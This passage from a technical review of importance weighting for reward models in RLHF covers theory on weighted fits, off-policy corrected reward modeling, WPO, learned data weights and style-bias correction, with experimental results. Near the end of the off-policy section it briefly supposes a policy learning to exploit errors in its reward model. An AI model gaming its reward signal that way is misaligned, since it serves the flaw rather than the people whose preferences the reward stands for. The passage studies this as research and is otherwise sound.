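Higuchi and colleagues prove that a constant fraction of the neurons recover $\theta$ for any fixed $\beta_1$ above a threshold that does not grow with $d$. Earlier analyses needed $\beta_1$ to grow with a power of $\log d$, which makes the weights nearly equal and the useful term $y^2/\beta_1$ very small.

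Their explanation for the threshold is that sharper weights would concentrate training on a few misleading high ratings before the network has a reliable representation. The theorem shows only that training succeeds above the threshold, not that it fails below it, but the explanation is plausible. With 10,000 ratings in 1,000 dimensions, if the weights reduce the effective sample size to 500, the heavily weighted ratings are too few to determine $\theta$, and many wrong directions fit them about equally well. Once the directions are right, the same 500 ratings could be enough, because only a curve in one variable remains to be fitted. This is a reason to use mild weights early in training and sharper ones later. The danger is probably smaller for a reward model that starts from a pretrained language model, because it already has many useful features.

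### From fitted scores to the value of the policy

In the second stage the directions stay fixed. The developer collects $n$ new ratings and fits the coefficients $a_j$ by weighted ridge regression, which minimises the weighted squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients. The resulting scores define a tilted policy at a temperature $\beta_2$, which can be lower than $\beta_1$.

Higuchi and colleagues compare the average true reward of this policy with that of the ideal tilted policy at a temperature $\beta^*$. They split the gap into three parts.

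The first part is the temperature mismatch, the reward lost by tilting at $\beta_2$ instead of $\beta^*$ even with perfect scores. It equals the variance of the reward under the tilted policy, integrated over $1/\beta$ between the two temperatures. When the temperatures are low and the reward has an ordinary rounded peak, the loss is about half the difference between the temperatures. For $g(u)=u-u^2/2$, the average reward is 0.450 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.403 at 0.2.

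The second part comes from truncation. A fitted polynomial can rise sharply far from the data, so the analysis allows only responses within a fixed distance of the origin in the directions that the rewards depend on. This restriction contributes at most a constant times $\beta_2$. Higuchi and colleagues note that other kinds of neurons may not need it.

Only the third part, the learning cost, depends on the fit. Its bound is proportional to

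$$\frac{D}{\beta_2}\;\min_c\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_w\big[(\hat r-r^*-c)^2\big]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_w$ is the average under the weighted training distribution and the constant $c$ absorbs any uniform shift in the scores. The coverage factor $D$ is large if the weighted data rarely include the responses that the ideal and fitted policies favour, or those favoured by policies in between. The bound uses the root of the squared error because the gap here leaves out the KL penalty, so errors matter to first order.

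### Weights from ratings and from a provisional reward model

In place of the unknown true reward, Higuchi and colleagues base the weights on either the observed rating $y$ or the score from a provisional reward model, an earlier version that stays fixed during the fit. Both of their bounds on the learning cost can be written, up to constants, as

$$\frac{D}{\beta_2}\left[\sqrt C\left(\frac1m+\varepsilon\right)+\left(\frac{C}{n\delta}\right)^{1/4}\right],$$

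and they hold with probability at least $1-4\delta$. Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far the recovered directions are from $\theta$, and $C$ is the ratio of the largest weight to the average weight.

The term with $1/m+\varepsilon$ comes from misspecification, since a finite network with slightly wrong directions cannot reproduce the reward exactly. Weighting can raise the average squared error of such an approximation by up to a factor of $C$. The last term comes from sampling and is the same as for $n/C$ equally weighted ratings, which is a worst case because the effective sample size is never below $n/C$.

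The two kinds of weights differ in how fast $C$ grows as the temperature falls. With weights from ratings and a rounded peak, $C$ grows like $\beta_2^{-1.5}$. The peak contributes 0.5 to the exponent, because responses near the maximum become rarer at low temperatures. Noise contributes the other 1, because the largest weights go to responses whose ratings happened to be too high. This growth is much slower than the exponential growth in the running example, where neither the reward nor the noise had an upper limit.

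A provisional model's scores don't contain the new rating noise, so if they were perfect, $C$ would grow only like $\beta_2^{-0.5}$. But errors in them can make $C$ much larger. The true reward depends on one direction, so its best responses form a slab where $\theta\cdot x$ is near the peak and everything else is free to vary. A wrong provisional model can depend on all the directions in the network, and its best responses may then form a small ball, where the component along every one of those directions is near a particular value. At $\beta_2=0.1$, the share of reference responses near a rounded peak scales like $\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.32$ for one direction, but like $0.32^{10}\approx0.00001$ for ten. The fit then depends on a few responses that the provisional model happens to overrate. The coverage factor can also rise, because the final policy may not favour these responses.

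The table shows how many times more ratings the developer would need to keep the sampling term constant after halving $\beta_2$. It assumes a rounded true peak, ten directions in the network and no change in $D$.

| Source of the weights | Growth of $C$ | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect provisional model | $\beta_2^{-0.5}$ | 23 times |
| Observed ratings | $\beta_2^{-1.5}$ | 45 times |
| Wrong provisional model with a rounded peak | $\beta_2^{-5}$ | 512 times |
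| Wrong provisional model, worst case | $\beta_2^{-10}$ | 16,384 times |

The worst case is very pessimistic. It assumes only that the provisional score doesn't change too abruptly. In the version Higuchi and colleagues prove, the provisional model still has its random initial coefficients. They point out that a developer could instead update the provisional model in blocks, refitting it on part of the data and recomputing the weights each time. The earlier example with slopes of 1, −1, 3 and −5 shows that such updates need not converge.

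Preference pairs contain no ratings to put in the exponent, so a developer who has only pairs needs a provisional model to estimate them, and the quality of that model matters a great deal.

### Which temperatures are admissible

A lower $\beta_2$ brings the policy closer to a cold target but raises the learning cost. Higuchi and colleagues call a temperature admissible if the bound on its learning cost is below a chosen tolerance. The developer can use the target temperature $\beta^*$ if it is admissible. If it isn't, Higuchi and colleagues recommend the admissible temperature with the smallest combined bound on mismatch and truncation. More ratings, more neurons and better features enlarge the admissible range, and a poor provisional model shrinks it.

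Suppose all unknown constants and $D$ equal 1, $n\delta$ is one million, and the tolerance is 0.1. The sampling term alone then gives a lowest admissible temperature of 0.43 with weights from ratings and 0.72 with the worst provisional model over ten directions. A hundred times more data lowers the first to 0.19 and the second only to 0.52.

These figures are useful for comparison but not for choosing settings. Even at 80% confidence, $n\delta$ equal to one million means 20 million ratings. The bounds are only upper limits, so a large value does not prove that a method performs badly. They also don't show how weighting compares with an equal-weight fit of the second stage. With many neurons and accurate directions, this network is nearly correctly specified, so equal weights should do well.

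### When the model is flexible enough to fit almost anything

Weighting should make less difference to a more flexible model. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues tested this with kernel ridge regression in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, using training inputs centred on 0 and test inputs centred on 1.5.

With a Gaussian kernel, which produces smooth curves, equal weights did slightly better than importance weights when the true function was also smooth, but importance weights did better when it was almost a step. With polynomials of degree 1 to 7, weighting clearly helped the straight-line fit.

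A Gaussian kernel can approximate the step function as closely as one likes, so with unlimited data and a vanishing penalty, both fits should approach the same function. The benefit came from limited data and a penalty that favours smoothness. A flexible model can therefore behave like a misspecified one when there is too little data to make use of its flexibility.

Extreme weights can still slow learning when the model is flexible. Gogolashvili and colleagues bound the error by a power of $n$ that depends on how large the weights can become. For one choice of smoothness and capacity in their theory, a hundred times more data reduces the bound 6.3-fold if the weights have an upper limit, but only 3.2-fold in the worst unbounded case they cover. Their analysis includes neural networks only in an approximation that leaves out changes to the features during training, which Higuchi and colleagues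 add. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) extends this theory to a broader family of methods that includes ridge regression.

### When the network fits every training example

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights can stop having an effect. They trained a network to tell 5,000 cat pictures from 5,000 dog pictures, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the effect of most weights had disappeared. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test picture, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. Each weighting's answer was a majority vote over nine runs, which tends to raise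 the first figure.

A simple case shows why this happens. Suppose a network can set the score gap $z$ of every preference pair separately, starting from zero. Gradient descent on the logistic loss with weight $w$ gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=\frac{w}{1+e^{z}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad z+e^{z}=1+wt.$$

At $t=0.1$, a pair with weight 1 has a gap of 0.05 and a pair with weight 10 has a gap of 0.44, about nine times as large. At $t=1{,}000$ the gaps are 6.9 and 9.2. Late in training $z$ is close to $\log w+\log t$, so the weight only adds a constant to a gap that keeps growing. Byrd and Lipton started from a related theorem by Soudry and colleagues (2017) about linear classifiers. If some boundary separates the classes perfectly, training converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which depends on where the examples are but not on their weights.

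In the experiments, an L2 penalty, which keeps the network's parameters small, restored some of the effect of the weights, but dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, did not. Batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, also preserved some effect, for reasons Byrd and Lipton could not determine. They were uneasy about these remedies because the strength of the weighting then depends on a setting chosen for other reasons. Removing examples from one class did have a lasting effect, since it changes where the training examples are.

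Flipping 5% of the labels made no meaningful difference, because the network memorised the wrong labels too. This matters for preference data because noise keeps the best Bradley-Terry gap finite only for a network that doesn't memorise individual labels.

Later work explained the result and also limited it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, analyzed it formally using the margins that gradient descent tends to produce. According to Gogolashvili and colleagues, their analysis also gives a bound on test error under which weights can still help. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that when training is finite, the benefit depends on how the weights change the margin and how well they balance the training and target distributions.

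The fading also depends on the loss function. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) attributes it to losses with exponential tails, such as the logistic loss, and shows that losses with polynomial tails respond better to weights even in overparameterised models. In the simple case above, a loss that falls like $1/z$ makes the gap grow like $(wt)^{1/3}$, so a weight of 10 keeps the gap about 2.2 times as large however long training lasts. With such a loss, however, a reward model's fitted gaps are no longer Bradley-Terry log odds. This may matter little for best-of-N, but a tilted policy depends on the spacing of the scores.

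*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) first learns a representation meant to keep whatever helps predict the label, then weights examples to correct the remaining shift in that representation. It finds that ignoring shifts that matter for the prediction causes bias and that correcting shifts that don't matter adds risk. For example, if a new policy writes in a different style that has no effect on quality, weighting by the full probability ratio adds variance without reducing bias.

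### One epoch on noisy labels

A reward model fine-tuned for about one epoch is in the early phase, where weights still have a strong effect. The closest evidence comes from Byrd and Lipton's test with BERT, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. BERT is tiny by current standards, and their weights depended on the label, whereas a reward model's weights should depend only on the responses. Still, with the more extreme weights, the share of test sentences labelled as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle, far more than the 3 or 4 for which developers usually fine-tuned BERT.

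Theory also suggests that weighting should have an effect. In a single pass, every update uses a new pair, so on average it follows the gradient of the weighted loss on the whole distribution of pairs. The network cannot revisit a pair and memorise its label. If judges prefer a response 73% of the time, similar pairs with opposite labels pull the reward gap back towards 1.

Weighting also makes updates noisier from the start of training. With the best-of-16 weight on one response per pair, the effective sample size is 12% of the actual one, so a batch of 64 pairs gives a gradient about as precise as one from 8 equally weighted pairs. The developer may have to lower the learning rate, and one epoch would then achieve less.

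In a short run, the nominal weights are also an unreliable measure of how strongly the weighting affects the fitted model. In the simple case above, a weight of 10 multiplied the gap by nine early in training and by 1.3 late in training, so the effect depends partly on the learning rate and the number of steps. Computing $e^{r/\beta}$ from the deployment temperature therefore does not guarantee that the fitted model corresponds to that temperature. It is safer to tune the flattening exponent using fresh labels on responses from the target.

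### Why a large network can still be misspecified

More parameters do not help if the score leaves out something that affects the judgement, such as differences between annotators. Suppose half of the annotators assign true rewards of 0, 2 and 4 to a short, a medium and a long answer, and the other half assign 0, 2 and 0. The medium answer beats the short one 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2. The long and medium answers tie, which corresponds to a gap of 0. Together, these gaps imply that the long answer should beat the short one by 2, or 88% of the time, but it wins only 74% of the time, a gap of 1.05.

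No set of three scores reproduces all three win rates, so a network of any size is misspecified here, and the weights on the pairs determine which win rates it fits most closely. If nearly all the weight is on comparisons with the short answer, the medium answer scores 0.95 higher than the long one, and best-of-N always picks it over the long one. If nearly all the weight is on short against medium and medium against long, the medium and long answers tie.

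Missing context causes a different problem. Suppose a reward model can detect a confident tone but can't check facts. Under the reference distribution 90% of confident answers are correct, but after reinforcement learning only 50% are. The model should therefore score confident answers lower, but weights from a provisional model that can't check facts either won't produce this change. They are the same for correct and incorrect confident answers, so the weighted share of correct ones stays at 90%. The ratio of the two language models' probabilities, which Ackermann and colleagues use in their off-policy correction, can correct this share. The ratio averages 0.56 for correct confident answers and 5 for incorrect ones, which brings the weighted share of correct ones down to 50%. If the missing information isn't in the text at all, for instance because the judge knew what the user intended,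 even this ratio may fail, since the correct score for the same text can be different under the target.

Limited training has a similar effect to limited capacity. One pass over a few hundred thousand pairs moves a pretrained network only part of the way to its best fit, and the network learns common, simple patterns before rare ones. A pattern that matters mainly among excellent responses may get too few updates under equal weights. Giving more weight to pairs of excellent responses can speed up learning of that pattern, though adding more such pairs would do the same with less added noise.

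## Experiments with weighted reward models for language models

In theory, weighting is better when the reward model is misspecified and data are plentiful, but experiments with language models have tested this only in part. The four methods below all weight preference pairs, but none of their experiments weights pairs by reward and then measures the result of best-of-N. All the evidence comes from research experiments, not deployed systems. Off-policy corrected reward modeling is the closest to the theory. Ackermann and colleagues designed it to keep a reward model accurate while reinforcement learning changes the policy.

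### Weights that follow the policy

Let $\pi_1$ be the language model that wrote the training responses and $\pi_i$ the policy after some reinforcement learning. The probability of seeing a particular labelled pair is the probability of the prompt, times the probability of each response, times the probability of the label. Only the response probabilities change when $\pi_i$ replaces $\pi_1$, so everything else cancels from the importance weight:

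$$w(x,a,b)=\frac{\pi_i(a\mid x)\,\pi_i(b\mid x)}{\pi_1(a\mid x)\,\pi_1(b\mid x)}.$$

A developer can calculate the weight without new responses or labels, because a language model can compute the probability of any text. The developer needs only access to the model that wrote the old responses. The weight also doesn't depend on which response was preferred.

This is the product weight from the theory. If reinforcement learning reaches its optimum, the weight becomes $e^{(\hat r_a+\hat r_b)/\beta}$ times a constant for each prompt. The method therefore weights the data for a selection rule, the tilted policy, using the current reward model as the provisional one. In practice, the weight depends on the policy that training actually reached.

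Ackermann and colleagues apply the weights in a loop:

1. Fit a reward model with equal weights, and train the policy on 100,000 generated responses. They mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
2. Compute the weights for the new policy and refit the reward model on the original pairs.
3. Continue training the policy with the new reward model. Measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of from $\pi_1$, and reset both the optimiser and the value network, which predicts rewards to make PPO's updates less noisy.
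4. Repeat from step 2.

Strictly, the reward model is out of date after every policy update, but refitting it that often would be far too expensive.

### Is ordinary RLHF inconsistent?

Ackermann and colleagues motivate the method by arguing that ordinary RLHF is inconsistent, meaning it may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the best approximation on responses from $\pi_1$, and $\theta^*$ the best approximation on responses from the current policy $\pi_i$. An equal-weight fit converges to $\theta^\circ$, which by definition cannot have a lower loss than $\theta^*$ on responses from $\pi_i$. They write that the losses are equal if $\pi_i=\pi_1$, and therefore typically only at the first training step.

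The argument depends on misspecification, because a correct model would have equal losses at every step. It does not establish how large the resulting error is.

They then compare the best policy under each reward model, using $\theta^*$ to score both. The policy optimised for $\theta^*$ must score at least as high as the other, whichever two reward models are compared. The comparison doesn't include the human reward, so the inequality doesn't establish that people would prefer the policy trained with $\theta^*$.

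There is a similar gap in the argument for finite data. Let $L_i$ be the average loss on pairs from $\pi_i$, $\hat\theta$ the equal-weight fit and $\tilde\theta$ the weighted fit. Their bound is

$$L_i(\hat\theta)-L_i(\tilde\theta)\;\le\;\big[L_i(\hat\theta)-L_1(\hat\theta)\big]+\big[L_1(\theta^*)-L_i(\theta^*)\big].$$

They state that both brackets are positive and don't vanish as the dataset grows, and conclude that this shows the benefit of weighting. However, the benefit could be zero even if its upper bound stays above zero. The brackets also need not both be positive. With a correct model and unlimited data, $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are equal, so one bracket is the negative of the other and the bound is zero.

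The conclusion holds without the bound. With unlimited data, the weighted fit converges to $\theta^*$, so the equal-weight fit's loss is higher by exactly $L_i(\theta^\circ)-L_i(\theta^*)$. This difference is positive whenever the model is wrong in a way that makes $\theta^\circ$ suboptimal for the current policy. However, Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a lower loss on the current policy's responses doesn't guarantee a better final policy.

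They also bound the error of the weighted fit itself. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_i(\tilde\theta)-L_i(\theta^*)\;\le\;W\left(4\,\mathfrak R_N+C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $W$ the largest possible weight and $C$ the largest possible loss. $\mathfrak R_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the model could fit random labels on $N$ pairs and typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. For an equal-weight fit on its own distribution, the bound is the same with $W=1$. A tenfold increase in $W$ therefore takes a hundred times more data to offset.

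For text, $W$ can be very large. Suppose the new policy makes every token (a word or piece of a word) 10% more likely in two responses of 50 tokens each. The pair's weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, and the bound would require about 190 million times as many pairs as with $W=1$. So the theorem gives no useful guarantee for full weights on language-model responses. Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights heavily in their language experiments, and a flattened fit no longer converges to $\theta^*$.

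### The two-dimensional example

They did use full weights in a small artificial problem. It has a single prompt, and each response is a point in a square with sides of length 3. The true reward has many ripples across the square, but the reward model is a network with only four hidden units, so it cannot represent them. The initial policy is a normal distribution around the centre with a variance of 0.7 in each direction.

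With ordinary PPO, the true reward rose and then fell as the reward model became less accurate on pairs from the new policy. Refitting the reward model with weights after every 200,000 samples restored its accuracy near the current policy, and after three rounds the policy was close to optimal.

These conditions suit weighting because the reward model is badly misspecified and having only two dimensions keeps the weights manageable. If the variance of a policy at the centre shrinks to 0.07, for instance, the density there rises only tenfold, so a pair's weight can reach 100. The example shows that the mechanism works, but it is weak evidence about text, where the probability ratio multiplies over dozens of tokens.

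### Results with language models

For the main experiments, Ackermann and colleagues used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, and Alpaca-Farm, a set of chatbot instructions that they restricted to short examples. The initial language model generated 278,496 pairs of responses. They labelled these pairs with a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters, and later used the same model to measure how often the trained policy's responses beat the dataset's reference responses. The response with the higher gold score was always labelled as the preferred one, so the labels contained no noise.

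The table gives these win rates in percent. It includes direct preference optimization (DPO) and its weighted version, Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), which both train the policy on pairs without a separate reward model.

| Task and starting model | PPO | DPO | WPO | Off-policy corrected, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 43.7 | 47.0 | 73.6 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 76.1 | 77.1 | 89.6 |
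| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 64.8 | 64.5 | 75.4 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 70.3 | 71.5 | 79.8 |
| Alpaca-Farm, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 12.4 | 10.9 | 24.5 |
| Alpaca-Farm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 67.6 | 64.5 | 69.5 |

The first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the corrected method. The complete method clearly beat PPO there, by 10.7 points, or nearly six standard errors. Every other row comes from a single seed. The 28-point gain with Pythia 2.8B probably overstates the method's advantage, because PPO did unusually badly in that run and even DPO beat it easily. For Pythia 6.9B, both the baseline and the corrected method used GRPO, a relative of PPO. On the chatbot task, the gains were only about 3 points.

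To check that the result didn't depend on the gold model, Ackermann and colleagues repeated the TL;DR experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both labeller and judge. PPO won 57.0% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and the corrected method won 62.9% after two rounds and 70.4% after three. The corrected method still beat PPO when they reduced the number of training pairs, although DPO and WPO did better than either when data were scarce.

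The corrected method takes modestly more computation than PPO. On eight A100 GPUs, three rounds took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for PPO. The final policy's answers were also slightly less varied. On average, 20 answers to a prompt fell into 11.3 groups with distinct meanings, compared with 11.9 for PPO.

### What the weights contributed

These results are for the whole loop, which changes other things besides the weights. Ackermann and colleagues tested two of these other changes separately on TL;DR with Pythia 1B, using one seed.

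| Method | Win rate | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with the value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% | −7.28 |

The new KL reference alone accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points that the full method gains in three rounds. With two rounds, the full method is only 1.1 points better than the version with only the new reference.

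The reference matters so much because resetting it weakens the penalty. The first round ideally produces a policy proportional to $\pi_1e^{\hat r/\beta}$. If a second round uses the same scores but measures the penalty from that policy, its optimum is proportional to $\pi_1e^{2\hat r/\beta}$, the same as a single round with $\beta$ halved. Lowering $\beta$ in ordinary PPO raised the gold score, but not to the level of the full method, so moving the reference in stages or refitting the reward model may also help.

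The weights themselves can hardly have provided that benefit, because the flattening exponent in the main experiments was 0.001. For a weight to double, the log of the probability ratio would have to reach about 693. Ackermann and colleagues also replaced $\pi_1$'s pair probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% $\pi_1$ and 10% $\pi_i$, which limits the ratio to 10 before flattening. The largest possible weight is then $10^{0.001}$, or 1.0023. Weights can fall further below 1, but even a log ratio of −100 lowers a pair's weight by only about 10%.

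In the running example with a curved reward, an exponent of 0.001 would remove only 0.1% of the bias. It would also barely increase the variance. If the log ratios have a standard deviation of 50, the effective sample size is 99.7% of the actual one. The graceful degradation with smaller datasets is therefore weak evidence about whether real importance weights would work with few pairs.

Ackermann and colleagues suggest that an exponent of 0.001 roughly turns the ratio into a geometric mean over tokens, since responses in the chatbot task have 106 tokens. But a pair of such responses has 212 tokens, so a geometric mean would require an exponent of 1/212, or 0.0047. If the policy doubled every token's probability, the geometric mean would be 2, but an exponent of 0.001 would give a weight of only 1.16, even without the mixture.

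They also tried larger exponents, with two rounds and no mixture. The middle column shows how much a pair with a log ratio of −100 would count.

| Exponent | Weight at a log ratio of −100 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 0.74 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 72.2% |
| PPO | – | 64.4% |

The results rise and fall as the weights become more uneven, with no upward trend. The differences are about as large as the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 2.9 points for two rounds and could hide a modest benefit from weighting. But nearly equal weights did as well as any others, and every setting beat PPO by at least 5 points, so most of the improvement must come from something other than the weighting.

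The effect of refitting frequency also suggests that out-of-date reward models were not the main problem. Refitting after every 10,000 training samples was much worse than after every 100,000, even though more frequent refitting keeps the reward model more up to date. Ackermann and colleagues say this is probably because the value network starts from scratch each time and is inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples. They may be right, but if so, the experiment cannot show a benefit from fresher weights.

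The remaining gain may come from the refitted reward model making somewhat different errors, even with nearly equal weights. A policy that has learned to exploit errors in the first model would lose that advantage under the second. None of the ablations tests this by running the same loop, with the new KL reference and the resets, but refitting with exactly equal weights. Without that comparison, the experiments support the loop as a training method but provide very little evidence for importance weighting in reward models.

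### Weighted Preference Optimization

Zhou and colleagues introduced WPO in 2024 to correct the same drift in DPO. DPO uses $\beta\log(\pi_i/\pi_1)$ as a response's reward and fits it to preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, so the policy learns directly from responses an earlier model wrote. WPO multiplies each pair's loss by $\pi_i(a)\,\pi_i(b)$, the probability that the current policy would write both responses.

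Ackermann and colleagues point out that WPO's weight is not the right correction because it leaves out the denominator, the response's probability under the original model. Suppose the probability of one response has risen from 0.02 to 0.04 and that of another has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05. Their importance weights are 2 and 0.5, but WPO gives the second response more weight, even though the policy has become less likely to produce it. The second response was already common in the training data, so WPO in effect counts its frequency twice. WPO's weight is correct only if the original model was equally likely to write every response.

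Ackermann and colleagues used the length-corrected variant of WPO, and stopped both DPO and WPO early because longer training made them worse. The win rates are mixed, although Ackermann and colleagues describe WPO as a consistent improvement over DPO. WPO was ahead in three of the six settings, including the one with three seeds, where it led by 3.3 points, and behind in the other three, by up to 3.1 points.

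WPO, like the off-policy correction, weights data for the current policy. But WPO doesn't fit a separate reward model, so these results don't show whether weighting would improve the scores a developer uses to choose among candidates.

### Weights learned from a target dataset

A developer who doesn't know the right formula for the weights can try to learn them. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, the researchers start with a large, mixed set of preference pairs and a small, carefully labelled target set. They compute how the trained reward model's loss on the target set would change if each training pair's weight changed slightly, and repeatedly adjust the weights in the direction that lowers this loss. This requires differentiating through the training process, which takes a lot of computation, so they usually divide each pass over the data into ten segments and update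 the weights after each one. Methods that account for only the next training step need less computation but worked significantly worse.

The main training set contained 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. One target set contained 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and coding, labelled by qualified annotators or automatic checks. The researchers kept another 6,796 pairs for testing. With equal weights, a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters had a test loss of 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 of a model that always predicts even odds. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557.

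The researchers also compared weighting with methods that estimate each pair's usefulness once and delete the least useful pairs. Learned weights reached a loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best deletion method. When the three deletion methods kept only the top 10% of pairs, their losses were between 1.02 and 1.76, far worse than guessing. The shorter response won in 81% of the pairs that one of these methods kept, compared with 40% in the full data, so a reward model could easily have learned to prefer short answers. The researchers caution that this audit doesn't prove that length caused the failure, but it does show how putting all the weight on a few pairs can introduce a new bias.

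Unlike the weights in the theory, these weights can depend on the label. A pair with a wrong label raises the target loss, so it gets a low weight, while the same pair with the right label would get a high one. This shifts the fitted rewards, as intended, because the developer trusts the target labels more than the training labels. In a test with 10,000 pairs that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, the weights on those pairs fell during training. In another test, the researchers took 45,000 human-labelled pairs and added 110,000 labelled by Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with the human labels 68% of the time. Training on the mixture beat training on the human-labelled pairs alone only when the weights were learned.

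The pairs in a target set can also be used as ordinary training data. When the researchers divided science, mathematics and coding pairs between learning the weights and training the reward model, they got the best result at every budget by reserving 250 pairs for the weights and training on the rest. Learned weights can overfit the target set. With 3,000 expert-level pairs from Arena as the target, the first few updates lowered the test loss and later ones raised it.

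To make the weights reusable, the researchers trained a formula with 4,609 parameters that computes a pair's weight from a numerical summary of its text. This worked about as well as learning a separate weight for each pair. Weights learned with the 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

These weights are chosen to suit a different dataset rather than a selection rule, except in one experiment in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, which chose them to improve a ranking of language models by their average reward. For Bradley-Terry reward models, the rank correlation between this ranking and the one from human comparisons was 0.541 with equal weights, 0.565 with weights for the ordinary target loss and 0.625 with weights for the ranking itself. Training the reward model directly to produce the right ranking gave only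 0.325. Over nine other divisions of the language models into training and test groups, the median correlations for the three Bradley-Terry weightings were 0.83, 0.88 and 0.95, in the same order.

This suggests that a practical way to fit a reward model for a decision is to keep the Bradley-Terry loss and use the decision only to choose the weights. The target can be any differentiable function of the reward model, so a developer with independent quality ratings could use the average rating under a tilted policy. That would tie the weights directly to the selection rule. The ranking experiment doesn't tie them this directly, because a reward model can rank language models well by their average scores and still pick the wrong response to an individual prompt.

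### Weights against length and style bias

*Patterning in Practice* uses weights to correct a known flaw in a reward model, its preference for long and elaborately formatted responses. The paper measures this preference with RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles, from short and plain to detailed and formatted. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the styles match in Normal pairs, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style in Hard pairs.

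The method, called patterning, starts with an ordinary reward model. The researchers sample 400 slightly altered versions of it that still fit the training data reasonably well, and measure how each training pair's loss varies with the benchmark losses across these versions. If versions that fit a pair unusually well also tend to do well on Hard pairs, giving that pair more weight should improve the Hard results. The researchers want a higher loss on Easy pairs and a lower loss on Hard ones, so they solve for the smallest change in the training pairs' weights that should produce both.

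They applied this method to Google's Gemma 2 9B with 74,508 training pairs. One version had a target for each of the three difficulty levels, and a finer version had a target for each of five subject areas at each level. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over five seeds. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
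| Equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With equal weights, the reward model scored the more elaborate wrong answer higher on most Hard pairs. The three-target weights raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points (standard error 1.2) and lowered Easy accuracy by almost the same amount. Accuracy fell slightly on Normal pairs, where style does not help identify the correct answer. So the weights made the model rely less on style without making it better at judging content. Whether this would improve best-of-N depends on the candidates. If elaborate style goes with correct answers as often as with wrong ones, the gains and losses would roughly cancel, at least when the candidates are as close in quality as the benchmark pairs.

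These weights are much more uneven than those in the off-policy correction. With three targets, they have a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.56, which makes the effective sample size about three quarters of the actual one. About 5% of the weights are negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the winner and the loser and used the weight's absolute value. With fifteen targets, they swapped 18% of the pairs.

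The three-target version also lowered accuracy from 96% to 52% on the Easy pairs for one type of RM-Bench question. These questions are harmless but sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, so a helpful answer is correct and a refusal is wrong. The researchers traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a much longer answer had beaten a short refusal. These pairs had received an average weight of only 0.27 because they also teach a model that longer is better. Setting their weights back to 1 reversed about two thirds of the drop and left the gain on Hard pairs intact.

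The fifteen-target version mostly avoided this problem but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2. Its overall gain of 1.7 points on RM-Bench is hard to interpret because the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the targets and to measure the result. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings, so neither benchmark is an independent test.

Computing the weights took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs. The results transferred well within the same model family. The three-target weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B. For Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. *Patterning in Practice* also cites SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model without retraining. Its best published gains on Hard pairs, for other reward models, were 10.3 points in its main version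 and 13.2 in a version that used RM-Bench examples to find the features.

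## Choosing comparisons and reducing variance instead of weighting

Weighting adjusts existing comparisons to represent the target distribution. A developer who can still collect labels can instead sample responses from that distribution, have people compare them, and fit the reward model with equal weights.

### Labelling responses from the target

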